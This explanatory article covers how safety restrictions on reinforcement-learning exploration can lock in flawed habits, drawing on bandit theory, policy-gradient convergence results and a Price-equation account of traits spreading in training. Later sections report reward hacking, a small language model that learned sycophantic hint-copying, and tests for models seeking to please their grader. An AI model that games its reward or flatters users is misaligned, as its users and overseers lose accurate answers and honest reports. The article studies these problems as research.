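# How Safety Limits on Exploration Can Lock In a Learning Agent's Habits

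## What does it mean to limit a learning agent's exploration for safety?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a chemical plant, a warehouse floor or a set of mathematics problems, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward. Engineers can make the agent safer by limiting what it may try. But the agent learns from what it tries, so those limits also prevent some of the experience that could correct its mistakes.

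The open textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) compares this kind of learning to a child learning to ride a bicycle. Nobody tells the child the correct handlebar angle, so the child tries something, stays up or falls, and adjusts. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a set of probabilities, by which it chooses its actions. It corresponds to how the child responds to each situation, such as the bicycle tipping left or a kerb coming up. Staying upright corresponds to reward. *Exploitation* means riding in whatever way has worked best so far, and *exploration* means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn about them. A child who only exploits might scoot along with both feet near the ground for years, because learning to pedal involves a few falls, but a child who tries something new at every corner gets hurt.

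The agent maximises a long-run total of rewards, usually with later ones discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is near 1, years of pedalling outweigh a week of falls. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, so the child never lifts their feet. The simplest way to explore is to take the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random one with some small probability.

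Random exploration does little harm in a simulator but is often unacceptable elsewhere. Bista gives the examples of a drone, which cannot crash thousands of times, and a medical system, which cannot test dangerous treatments at random. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan.

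### How reward changes a policy

Many modern agents learn by *policy gradient*. The policy is a neural network that gives each action *a* in each situation *s* a probability π(a | s). The agent samples an action, some reward follows, and training moves the network's internal numbers in the direction

reward × ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient term, ∇ log π, points towards settings that make the sampled action more likely. The reward determines how far to move, and a negative reward reverses the direction. The calculation doesn't require a model of the environment because it differentiates only the policy.

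A policy might give three actions probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the agent picks the second action and earns a reward of 1, a single update with a step size of 1 on the scores behind those probabilities changes the probabilities to about 0.14, 0.68 and 0.18. The other two actions become less likely, although the agent tried neither, because probabilities must sum to one. Most practical methods reduce this effect by replacing the raw reward with the *advantage*, which is the reward minus what the agent could expect in that situation anyway, so a result that only matches expectations changes nothing. But an action still has to occur before its own results can raise its probability.

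Language models can learn in the same way, with a whole written answer as the action. One widely used policy-gradient method is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, with which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explains, an older method called PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict reward. GRPO does without it. The model writes a group of attempts at the same prompt, a checker or a scoring model rewards each one, and the group supplies the comparison:

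advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a math problem, and the checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about +1.73 and each failure's is about −0.58. Training makes the successful attempt more likely and the other three less likely.

If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no reward signal. According to *RePO* (2025), this happens when tasks are too easy or too hard, and also when the model's attempts have lost their variety. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) also traces stalled learning to groups of attempts that are too alike. If every attempt in the group contains the same flaw, and the flaw lowers each one's reward by the same amount, subtracting the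 mean cancels that reduction, so the flaw goes uncorrected even though the reward penalised it.

### Five ways to restrict an agent

Designers restrict exploration in five main ways, and often use several at once.

A *cost limit* caps the expected total of a harm signal that is separate from reward. Its formal statement is the constrained decision problem (in the literature, a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP):

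maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here R(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns, C(π) is its average total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. In the version that *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies, the agent must meet the limit in the real environment without knowing in advance how that environment responds to its actions. Cost limits suit harms that people can tolerate in small amounts. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a plant controller that incurs a cost whenever the temperature enters an unsafe range. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so the plant may still overheat on a particular run. Simply subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward may not prevent harm, because, as Bista notes, an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose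 to collide if it expects to earn more than that elsewhere. Training algorithms often enforce the limit with a penalty per unit of cost, which they raise while the agent exceeds the limit.

Some harms are too serious to limit only on average. For these, engineers define a set of *permitted actions* and put a filter, called a shield or an action mask, between the agent and the world. The filter checks each action that the policy proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones, so that a drone, for example, never flies into another drone. This can be much stricter than a cost limit. *ProSh* (2025) describes a tiny problem with a cost limit of 0.5 in which the best policy takes a certain action exactly half the time, which exactly meets the limit. A conventional shield would block that action altogether. Bista stresses that training should credit results to the action the agent actually carried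 out, not to the one it proposed. The agent therefore gets no record of how a blocked action would have turned out.

Both of these methods require someone to name the harm beforehand. An *impact penalty* is meant for harms that nobody listed, such as a robot knocking over a vase on its shortest route. The agent loses reward in proportion to how much it changes its surroundings relative to some *baseline*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) separates the design into two choices, the baseline and the measure of deviation from it. The baseline might be the state of the world at the start, or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Neither is obviously right. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) warns that doing nothing is not always safe. For example, an agent driving a car at motorway speed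 could cause a crash by doing nothing.

*Pessimism* means valuing an uncertain action at the low end of what the data allow. It matters most in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of past records. If the agent overrates a rarely recorded action, it cannot test the action to correct the estimate, so it will choose an action that may fail in use. A pessimistic agent guards against this by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from every estimate. Suppose the records contain a thousand trials of one treatment, with an average benefit of 0.60 and a margin of 0.03, and four trials of another, with an average of 0.90 and a margin of 0.50. The low ends are 0.57 and 0.40, so the agent picks the better-tested treatment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts pessimism with optimism, the usual approach when an agent can still experiment, which favours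 uncertain actions in order to learn about them.

According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pessimism does little damage when the records cover the best policy's actions well. When they don't, the agent may miss an excellent option. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a pessimistic policy avoids thinly covered regions even where the true value might be high.

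The last restriction is the usual one for language models. A *KL penalty* deducts reward as the model's probabilities move away from those of a *reference policy*, a fixed earlier version of the same model. Developers use it because their reward is often an imperfect measure of quality, and a model trained hard against it can start producing poor text that scores well. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages, over the answers the model now gives, the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. It is largest when the model favors answers that the reference policy rarely gave. Raising an answer's probability from one in four to one in two gives a divergence of about 0.14, while raising it from one in a thousand to one in two gives about 2.76, some nineteen times as much. The penalty is the same whether the new answer is good or bad. This became a practical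 problem for DeepSeek in long training runs. Its team periodically replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model, to balance room for exploration against stability. Any flaws the model had picked up by then became part of the new reference.

### Poor habits and harmful ones

An agent's *habit* is a behaviour it already performs often, either because the behaviour earned reward earlier or because the agent started out with it. Well-meant teaching can create the second kind of habit. The DeepSeek team reports that training a model on human-written answers first may hold back its exploration, since people tend to leave out steps such as reflecting on an answer and verifying it.

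Training is meant to produce habits, and most of them are useful. *Entrenchment* occurs when a flawed habit persists because training no longer produces the evidence that would correct it, or produces the evidence and does not use it. For example, a shield that blocks the better action prevents the evidence from arising, while a pessimistic learner may have four good results on record and still discount them. Entrenchment can also happen without a safety limit. Bista describes policies that settle too early on a few actions, after which the agent "keeps reinforcing early choices" even if better ones exist.

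Flawed habits can be *poor* or *harmful*. A poor habit earns less reward than the agent could get. The child who scoots instead of pedalling has a poor habit, which is slow but hurts nobody. A harmful habit earns high reward but does damage. Suppose the same child, a few years later, rides to school along the pavement, weaving between pedestrians, and gets praise for arriving early because arrival time is the only measure. In an artificial agent, the equivalent is *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward by means the designers did not want.

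Poor habits and harmful habits also need different remedies. Exploration alone can fix a poor habit, because the better action brings more reward once the agent has tried it often enough. It may do nothing for a harmful one. The child could try the road, find it slower, and go back to the pavement more convinced than before. Someone has to start counting the near misses, which for an agent means changing the reward or adding a cost. Evidence about one kind of habit is therefore weak evidence about the other. Most of the experimental evidence shows restricted agents ending up with low reward, which means they got stuck on a poor policy. Fewer experiments show an agent stuck on a policy that hurts someone.

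Now suppose the child's parents forbid riding on the road. This sensible rule keeps the child out of heavy traffic. But because it does not distinguish between roads, it also rules out the quiet street with a cycle lane, where the child would endanger nobody. If the parents later complain about the near misses, the child can slow down on the pavement but cannot move to the quiet street, which would help most.

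Restrictions on artificial agents also cannot, by themselves, separate dangerous experiments from needed corrections. Pessimism discourages actions with little data, a KL penalty discourages actions the reference policy rarely took, and an impact penalty discourages actions with large effects. A dangerous experiment can have all of these properties, and so can the correction that a flawed agent needs. Cost limits and lists of permitted actions measure danger more directly, but only the danger that someone thought to specify. A limit on cost during training can also forbid the clumsy early attempts through which an agent would learn a safer way of working. Whether a limit makes an agent safer depends on what the agent had already learned when the limit took effect, and on whether it can get evidence about the better action in some other way.

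## Why does an agent that stops exploring keep what it already does?

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, while action B gives a reward of 1 in 80% of trials and nothing otherwise. The agent tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, A gives a reward on its first trial and B does not, so A's average is 1 and B's is 0. Later failures pull A's average down towards 0.5, but its first success always keeps it above zero. B's average stays at zero because the agent never tries B again. On average, the agent receives 0.3 less per round than it would by choosing B.

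The true risk is somewhat higher than 10% because other sequences lead to the same outcome. For example, both actions may fail at first, and A may then give a reward before B does. More trials at the start make this outcome less likely but still possible. If the agent tries each action twice, the probability that B fails both times and A gives a reward at least once is still 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03.

The agent's estimate of A becomes very accurate in all of these cases, but its estimate of B stays wrong because the agent has stopped choosing B and gets no new evidence about it.

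### When greedy learning works

Researchers call a repeated choice like this a *bandit problem*, after the slot machine, and the rule of always taking the action that currently looks best the *greedy algorithm*. Greedy learning does well in some large experiments, despite the poor reputation it has gained from examples like the one above. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when it fails for any problem with finitely many actions and finitely many possible payoff tables.

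A payoff table lists the average payoff of every action. The agent starts with a set of tables it considers possible, one of which is true. The set reflects what the designers know in advance, for example that similar actions have similar payoffs. In each round, the agent uses least squares to find the table that best fits the payoffs so far, then takes the best action in that table. Its *regret* is the total payoff it has lost compared with always taking the truly best action. This method, called greedy learning, succeeds if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and fails if expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

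Whether the agent can get stuck on an inferior action depends on whether knowing that action's payoff is enough to tell that it is inferior. Suppose the agent knows the exact average payoff of one inferior action and nothing else. Slivkins and colleagues call the action *self-identifiable* if it is inferior in every payoff table consistent with that average. If the action is the best one in some consistent table, that table is a *decoy*. A problem has a decoy exactly when at least one inferior action is not self-identifiable.

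In the opening example, the true table is A = 0.5, B = 0.8. If the agent's set also contains the table A = 0.5, B = 0.2, that table is a decoy. A has the value 0.5 in both tables, so the agent can't tell them apart no matter how many more times it tries A.

The theorem has two halves. In the formulas, K is the number of actions and T₀ is the number of starting trials. In the first half, Γ is the smallest non-zero difference, on any action, between the true table and any other table. The second half uses the decoy in place of the true table.

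- If every inferior action is self-identifiable, expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ)² × O(log t), whatever the starting data.
- If there is a decoy, and the agent starts with one trial of each action, then with some probability p > 0 it takes the decoy's favoured action in every later round. This p is at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)).

The first bound grows very slowly, since log t only doubles when t goes from a thousand rounds to a million. To prove it, Slivkins and colleagues consider an inferior action that the agent has taken many times. By then, the action's recorded average must be very close to its true value, so any table that gives the action a different value fits the data worse than the true table does. The best-fitting table therefore has the right value for the action. Self-identifiability then implies that the action is not the best one in that table, so the agent stops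 taking it.

The second half requires two unlucky events. In the example, B's single trial must come out close to the decoy's 0.2, and A's running average must stay close to 0.5 in every later round. A running average changes less as trials accumulate, so there is a positive probability that A's always stays close enough. The two events are independent because the first depends only on B and the second only on A, so the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities, which is positive. When both happen, the decoy remains the best fit forever.

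Greedy learning succeeds exactly when the agent can tell from a bad action's own payoff that the action is bad. Such problems don't require deliberate exploration and are easy for almost any method. Slivkins and colleagues show that an algorithm succeeds on them as long as it stops taking an action once it has established, with high confidence, the action's payoff and that another action is better.

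Some problems do have this property. If the agent knows that the two payoffs in the opening example add up to 1.3, then once it learns that A pays 0.5, it can infer that B pays 0.8. A more practical example is a website that recommends articles to a stream of different visitors, where the payoff is a weighted sum of features of the visitor and the article. If each article's features vary enough from visitor to visitor, and in principle even slight variation is enough, the agent eventually learns all the weights under any recommendation policy.

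Suppose one article has a feature that no other article shares. An agent that starts with too low a weight for that feature will never recommend the article, so it will never correct the weight. Slivkins and colleagues build a decoy of this kind by changing one weight from 1 to −1.

Without varied visitors, problems normally have decoys. For example, a machine might have two switches, each counting as +1 when up and −1 when down, and pay 0.75 × (first switch) + 0.25 × (second switch). The best setting has both switches up and pays 1. An agent that keeps the first up and the second down earns 0.5. It would also earn 0.5 if the weights were 0.25 and −0.25, and then its setting would be the best possible. The agent can't tell these two cases apart while it keeps that setting, so it can't discover its mistake. By the same kind of argument, decoys exist for almost all problems in which payoffs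 are linear, or polynomial, or constrained only to be similar for similar actions.

The theorem shows that permanent failure is possible but gives only a lower bound on its probability. With ten actions and Γ = 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000, so this bound may be far too small to matter in practice. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that it could be very low. The actual probability can be higher, and in the opening example it is at least one in ten.

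The result also extends to agents that act over many steps and observe more than their reward. The agent then chooses a whole policy, and a decoy is a different model of the environment that matches the real one on everything the agent observes while following its present policy. An agent with an established habit is in a similar situation. If the reward leaves out some harm the habit does, the habit may be the policy with the highest reward, and the agent would keep it even without a decoy. If the reward does count the harm, the agent may have an accurate record of the damage and still keep the habit, because its estimate of the safer alternative is wrong.

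### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) explains why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change. It uses Mark Twain's joke that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what has not will lose some good options to early bad luck. They keep trying an option they overrate, which corrects their estimate, but they stop trying one they underrate, so that error remains. This happens most with risky options, which are more likely to produce a bad result early, and with new ones, which have no record to offset it.

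This bias also arises when a learner takes fewer samples of something that looks bad without avoiding it entirely, a case considered in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024). Suppose payoffs vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. In expectation, an early average of +1 shrinks to 2/12, or about 0.17, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across many learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of them are negative. If the standard deviation is 5, the bias is five times as large.

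Denrell proves that the direction of the bias is the same for any payoff distribution and any rule that takes more samples after better early results. Updating by Bayes' rule only partly removes the bias. The learner's errors average zero, but in the standard case, where payoffs and prior are both normally distributed, most learners still underestimate the action's payoff. The bias fades as samples accumulate, so an agent that tries an underrated action less often will recover slowly, but one that has stopped trying it will not recover.

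This matters for safety because accidents are often rare. Suppose a delivery robot has a long record on a familiar route, where it collides with something on 3 trips in 100. It tries a new route with a true collision rate of 1 in 100, and always takes whichever route has the lower recorded rate. If it has a collision within its first 33 trips on the new route, that route's recorded rate rises above 3%, since 1/33 is slightly more than 3%, and the robot goes back to the familiar route for good. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99³³, or about 28%. Over the next 10,000 trips, a robot that has gone back will average about 300 collisions, compared with about 100 on the new route.

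The robot can also make the opposite error, when a new route is worse than the old one but looks safe for the first few trips. If the new route has a collision rate of 10% and the robot keeps using it, then about 97% of the time a first collision within 33 trips sends the robot back to the familiar route, which corrects the mistake.

A stricter rule could forbid any route after its first collision. The new route would then have a 63% chance of being forbidden within 100 trips, and would certainly be forbidden eventually. Leaving a route after an early collision may still be sensible, because one collision in five trips is much more likely on a dangerous route than on a safe one. The lasting damage comes from never testing the route again. Denrell and March point out that every remedy has a drawback. Slower, less precise or more forgetful learning gives risky and new options more chances,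 but it also prolongs the use of options that really are bad.

People fall into similar traps. Denrell cites research that uses the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, because someone who expects to be cheated avoids the dealings that might prove otherwise. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* describes a version that involves attention. People learning to sort things into categories tend to concentrate on a few features, so they may miss evidence that another feature matters. The paper reports simulations of this process, followed by an experiment in which people's decisions showed a bias linked to selective attention. It also uses the models to design ways of reducing the bias. Changing what a learner attends to can therefore matter even when no action is forbidden.

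### Why agents that act at random still commit early

A policy-gradient agent draws its actions at random from its policy. The usual way of turning scores into probabilities, called *softmax*, never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so in every round there is some chance that the agent will try something else. But if that chance shrinks fast enough, the agent may never do so.

The probability that an agent repeats one action forever is the product of that action's probabilities in all future rounds. Suppose the combined probability of all the other actions falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of never trying any of them is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which approaches zero, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. If their combined probability instead falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which approaches 1/2. Half of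 such agents will repeat the same action forever, even though they had some chance of trying another in every round.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turn this into a test for learning algorithms in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. They suppose that the agent happens to draw the same action in every round, and measure how fast training pushes the total probability of all other actions towards zero. If that probability falls like 1/t^α, where t is the number of rounds, the algorithm's *committal rate* for the repeated action is α. They prove that an algorithm with a committal rate above 1 for any inferior action is not guaranteed to reach the best one.

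Plain policy gradient passes this test and a popular faster variant fails it. After the agent takes action *a* and receives reward r, the two methods raise that action's score by different amounts:

- plain policy gradient: learning rate × r × (1 − π(a))
- natural policy gradient: learning rate × r ÷ π(a)

The learning rate is the step size, and π(a) is the current probability of the action. If π(a) is 0.99 and the learning rate times the reward is 0.1, the plain method adds 0.001 and the natural method adds about 0.101. The plain method's steps shrink as the policy becomes more one-sided, which gives it a committal rate of 1. Because the natural method's steps don't, the probability of the other actions falls exponentially and the committal rate is infinite. Mei and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient has a positive probability of ending up on any action, good or bad.

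The analysis assumes that rewards are positive and that the agent observes them without noise. The agent is therefore not misled by an unlucky payoff, as it was in the opening example, and the only luck is in which action it draws first. The result is relevant to common practice because widely used methods such as PPO are modeled on natural policy gradient, although the theorem does not cover PPO itself.

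Mei and colleagues show that an algorithm that converges faster than 1/t must sometimes fail to reach the best action, unless something outside the agent's own trials tells it which actions are good. Running the algorithm several times reduces this risk. If each run gets stuck 20% of the time, five independent runs all get stuck about 3 times in 10,000. Far more runs may be needed if each starts with a policy that gives the best action almost no chance.

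How quickly an agent commits also depends on the *baseline*, the number that training subtracts from the reward. (This baseline is a reward level, unlike the reference state that an impact penalty uses.) Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied two actions that always pay 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, even the worthless action has an adjusted reward of 0 − (−1) = +1, so taking it makes the agent more likely to take it again. They ran natural policy gradient 100 times, for 200 steps each, at three learning rates. The agent settled on the worthless action in 5% of runs at the lowest rate, 14% at the middle rate and 22% at the highest. A baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this because it gives the worthless action a negative adjusted reward, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat it.

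Engineers usually choose baselines to make the updates less noisy. Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that produce equally noisy updates and still got different results, so noise was not the explanation. Their agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. At the start, it took the zero-reward action about 88% of the time and the best action less than 1% of the time. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with the lower one moved from the zero-reward action to the 0.7 action and settled there.

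They found a similar pattern in a task with many steps. An agent started in one room of a four-room grid, with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 in the neighbouring rooms and 1 in the farthest. At the lowest baseline, it got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines produced more varied behaviour and better results, though not a perfect policy. The habits in all these experiments were poor, and none of the tests involved harm.

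Chung and colleagues trace the problem to a "vicious cycle" in which bad updates lead to worse choices of action, which lead to more bad updates. They prove that natural policy gradient reaches the best action if a separate rule chooses which actions to try and keeps the probability of each one high enough. An upper limit on what the agent may try makes that condition harder to meet, unless the agent has another way to learn about actions it doesn't take.

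Mei, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, later proved that using the policy's own expected reward as the baseline is enough to make natural policy gradient converge, again assuming noise-free rewards. Subtracting that baseline, which gives the advantage, helps by making the updates less aggressive. But it can do little for a policy that already strongly favors one action, because the expected reward then almost equals that action's reward, and repeating the action barely changes the policy.

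### How long recovery can take

Theoretical guarantees for plain policy gradient have become stronger. Mei, Zhong, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that it reaches the best action if the learning rate is small enough. Mei, Dai, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Small steps no more*, removed that condition. They proved that the method reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, even with noisy rewards, provided no two actions have exactly the same average payoff. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to certain policies that compute their scores from shared features of the actions.

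These guarantees describe what happens eventually, which can take a very long time because an agent that rarely tries the better action has few chances to reinforce it. In the opening example, with a learning rate of 0.1, suppose the agent has come to take the better action, B, only once in 1,000 rounds. If the scores follow their average update exactly, B needs about 17,000 rounds to return to a probability of one half. Starting from one in a million, it needs about 17 million.

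The experiments in *Small steps no more* show such delays. They used a problem with four actions, whose average payoffs were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The earlier proof required a learning rate below about 0.00007, but the experiments used rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with ten runs of a million steps at each. All the runs at 1 and 10 quickly found the best action. At the end, one run in ten was still far from it at 100, and three in ten were at 1,000. The runs that escaped at these high rates then converged faster than the others. One run at 100 made almost no progress for a long time and then recovered, as the theorem predicts.

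The learning rate is harder to choose when the two best actions have similar average rewards. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, examined a problem with a best action, a second-best action with a slightly lower average reward, and a number of much worse actions. As training abandons the much worse actions, their probability passes to the top two, but rarely in equal shares. Unless the learning rate is very small, one of the top two, effectively chosen at random, has nearly all the probability by the time the bad actions have gone. If it is the second-best action, the agent keeps getting slightly less reward on average than it could. To avoid this, the learning rate must be roughly as small as the square of the gap between the top two average rewards, so a gap of 0.01 requires a rate of around 0.0001.

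Lattimore's proof uses a smoothed, continuous-time version of the algorithm. Lattimore's *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) shows that regret in the ordinary step-by-step version grows only logarithmically if the learning rate is small enough. But the bound is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the rate to protect against early commitment also weakens the guarantee on how fast the agent learns.

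*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves logarithmic regret at larger learning rates, up to a threshold that shrinks in proportion to the gap instead of its square. This is compatible with the pessimistic result because the regret bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of actions. In Lattimore's example, the number of actions rises with the length of the run, and the term becomes so large that the bound allows the agent to stay on the runner-up throughout.

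All of these guarantees apply to a single choice that the agent faces repeatedly. Mei and colleagues note that in tasks with many situations, the speed of plain policy gradient can depend on a constant that shrinks exponentially as the number of situations grows, even when the agent knows the exact direction of improvement at every step.

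## How do unwanted habits come to pay, and what does it take to train them out?

A flawed habit can take hold in a language model even when the reward is correct. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls a trait a *hitchhiker* if the reward does not target it but training still makes it more or less common, because it tends to appear in answers that score well or badly. A similar effect occurred in silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed in 1959. He chose them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

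### The Price equation

A trait here is any property that someone can score, such as whether an answer flatters the user. An output's trait score is s, and the trait level, T, is the average of s over everything the model might write, weighted by probability.

A training update changes how likely each output is. An output's weight, ω, is its probability after the update divided by its probability before, so an output that becomes twice as likely has a weight of 2. Probabilities sum to 1 both before and after the update, so the average weight is 1 when each output is counted in proportion to its probability before the update.

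Let E stand for an average taken with the old probabilities, and let s′ be the score after the update. The change in the trait level is then

ΔT = E[ω s′] − E[s]

= (E[ω s] − E[s]) + E[ω (s′ − s)]

= Cov(ω, s) + E[ω (s′ − s)]

The last step uses the definition of covariance, E[ω s] − E[ω] E[s], with E[ω] = 1. The result is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to track a trait's average across generations under natural selection.

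The covariance is the *selection* term. It is positive if training tends to raise the probability of outputs that have the trait. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and flattering, 20% are correct and plain, 10% are wrong and flattering, and 40% are wrong and plain. An update that rewards only correctness makes every correct answer 1.4 times as likely and every wrong one 0.6 times as likely. The share of flattering answers rises from 40% to 0.30 × 1.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 48%. If flattery had been equally common among correct and wrong answers, its share would not have changed.

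The second term, *transmission*, covers changes in the score of a given output. In biology, it accounts for differences between offspring and their parents. The term is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits inside the model, since an updated model may write the same answer with different internal activity.

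Soubki and colleagues first tried the equation on a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality score determined how likely an answer was to earn reward. Some answers also had a trait that had no effect on reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it was more common among high-quality answers and became rarer when it was less common among them.

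The equation is an identity, so unlike a theory, it cannot turn out to be false. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of bookkeeping. Calculating the weights requires the updated model, so the equation can explain a change only after it has happened.

### A model that learned to trust bad hints

Their main experiment studied *sycophancy*, here a model's tendency to change its answer to match a user's suggestion. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each question had four options and, except in the control runs, a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, whether or not it matched the hint.

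Each condition had three runs, for 18 in all. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question. Training used a simplified form of GRPO without a KL penalty, so nothing kept the model near its starting point.

To measure sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues gave every model the same 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They calculated how often a model chose a wrong option when that option was the hint, minus how often it chose the same option when the hint was a different one. This subtraction cancels out ordinary arithmetic mistakes. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

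Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, ended up following almost none. The team estimated the selection terms from sampled answers, and the sum of these terms over the whole run came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

The dividing line exists because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a hint with the same accuracy is no better than a guess. Copying a hint that is right half the time doubles the score of a model that cannot do the sum. Copying hints therefore earned more reward, even though nobody wrote hints into the reward. This makes it more like a shortcut than like the foxes' ears, which did nothing to make them tame.

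A model that worked out the sums correctly would have earned even more reward, but copying makes that harder to discover. Suppose half the hints are right, and a model copies the hint 99% of the time and otherwise picks another letter at random. In about 92% of groups of eight answers, every answer copies the hint and gets the same score, so GRPO learns nothing from them. In another 3.9%, the hint is right and a different answer scores lower, which strengthens copying. The hint is wrong and a randomly chosen letter is right in only about 1.3% of groups. These figures are illustrative, since Soubki and colleagues did not test how hard the habit would be to remove. The habit they produced led the models to give fewer correct answers, and the experiment did not involve harm.

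### How widely do unrewarded traits spread?

The team also followed traits inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while training it on school mathematics problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They tracked 15 of these features: five associated with correct answers at the start, five with wrong answers, and five with neither. They kept the transmission term at zero by training only the layers after the one where they measured the features.

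Features associated with correct answers generally grew stronger and those associated with wrong answers grew weaker, while unrelated features stayed close to their initial levels overall. Most of the change came within the first three to five of 20 updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. This early plateau supports Soubki and colleagues' recommendation to check for unwanted traits throughout training as well as at the end.

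*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a model's traits more common. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for measuring those pressures, which the team verified on a range of training pipelines and models. Developers who can tell which pressure makes a misaligned trait spread can change that pressure instead of trying to suppress the trait afterwards. Apollo Research regards current arguments about how traits spread as mostly qualitative, and measurements would help settle them.

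Unrewarded traits do not spread in every training run. Apollo and OpenAI earlier devised a test for *reward-seeking*, the tendency of a model to care about pleasing whatever grades it instead of doing the intended task. The test uses invented documents to teach a model what its grader and some other authority, such as users or the law, each like, then tracks which one the model tries to please during reinforcement learning. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This single negative result does not show whether the difference comes from the model, its training tasks or the amount of training.

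Forecasting which traits will move together is difficult too. Researchers trained models towards and away from each of 24 tendencies, measured what happened to the others, and invited outsiders to predict part of the results beforehand. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports that the best predictions had a rank correlation with the results of 0.36 or 0.30, depending on how the scoring treated blanks. An uninformed forecast would score about 0, and the highest achievable score was about 0.85. These models learned from example answers rather than reward, but a designer who suppresses one trait through reward faces a similar problem in predicting what else will change.

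### Three conditions for training out a habit

The selection term also shows what it takes to reverse a habit. The following argument is derived from the Price equation, not from experiments.

Suppose a model does one of two things, a flawed habit or a better alternative, and q is the share of the time that it does the better one. Give the better behaviour a trait score of 1 and the habit a score of 0. The selection term becomes

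change in q = q × (1 − q) × (weight of better behaviour − weight of habit)

The product q(1 − q) measures variation. It is zero if the model only ever does one of the two things. The difference between the weights depends on how much more reward the better behaviour earns and on how strongly the update responds to reward. In a standard idealised update, the odds of the better behaviour, q ÷ (1 − q), grow by a factor of

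e^(step size × reward difference)

where e is about 2.718.

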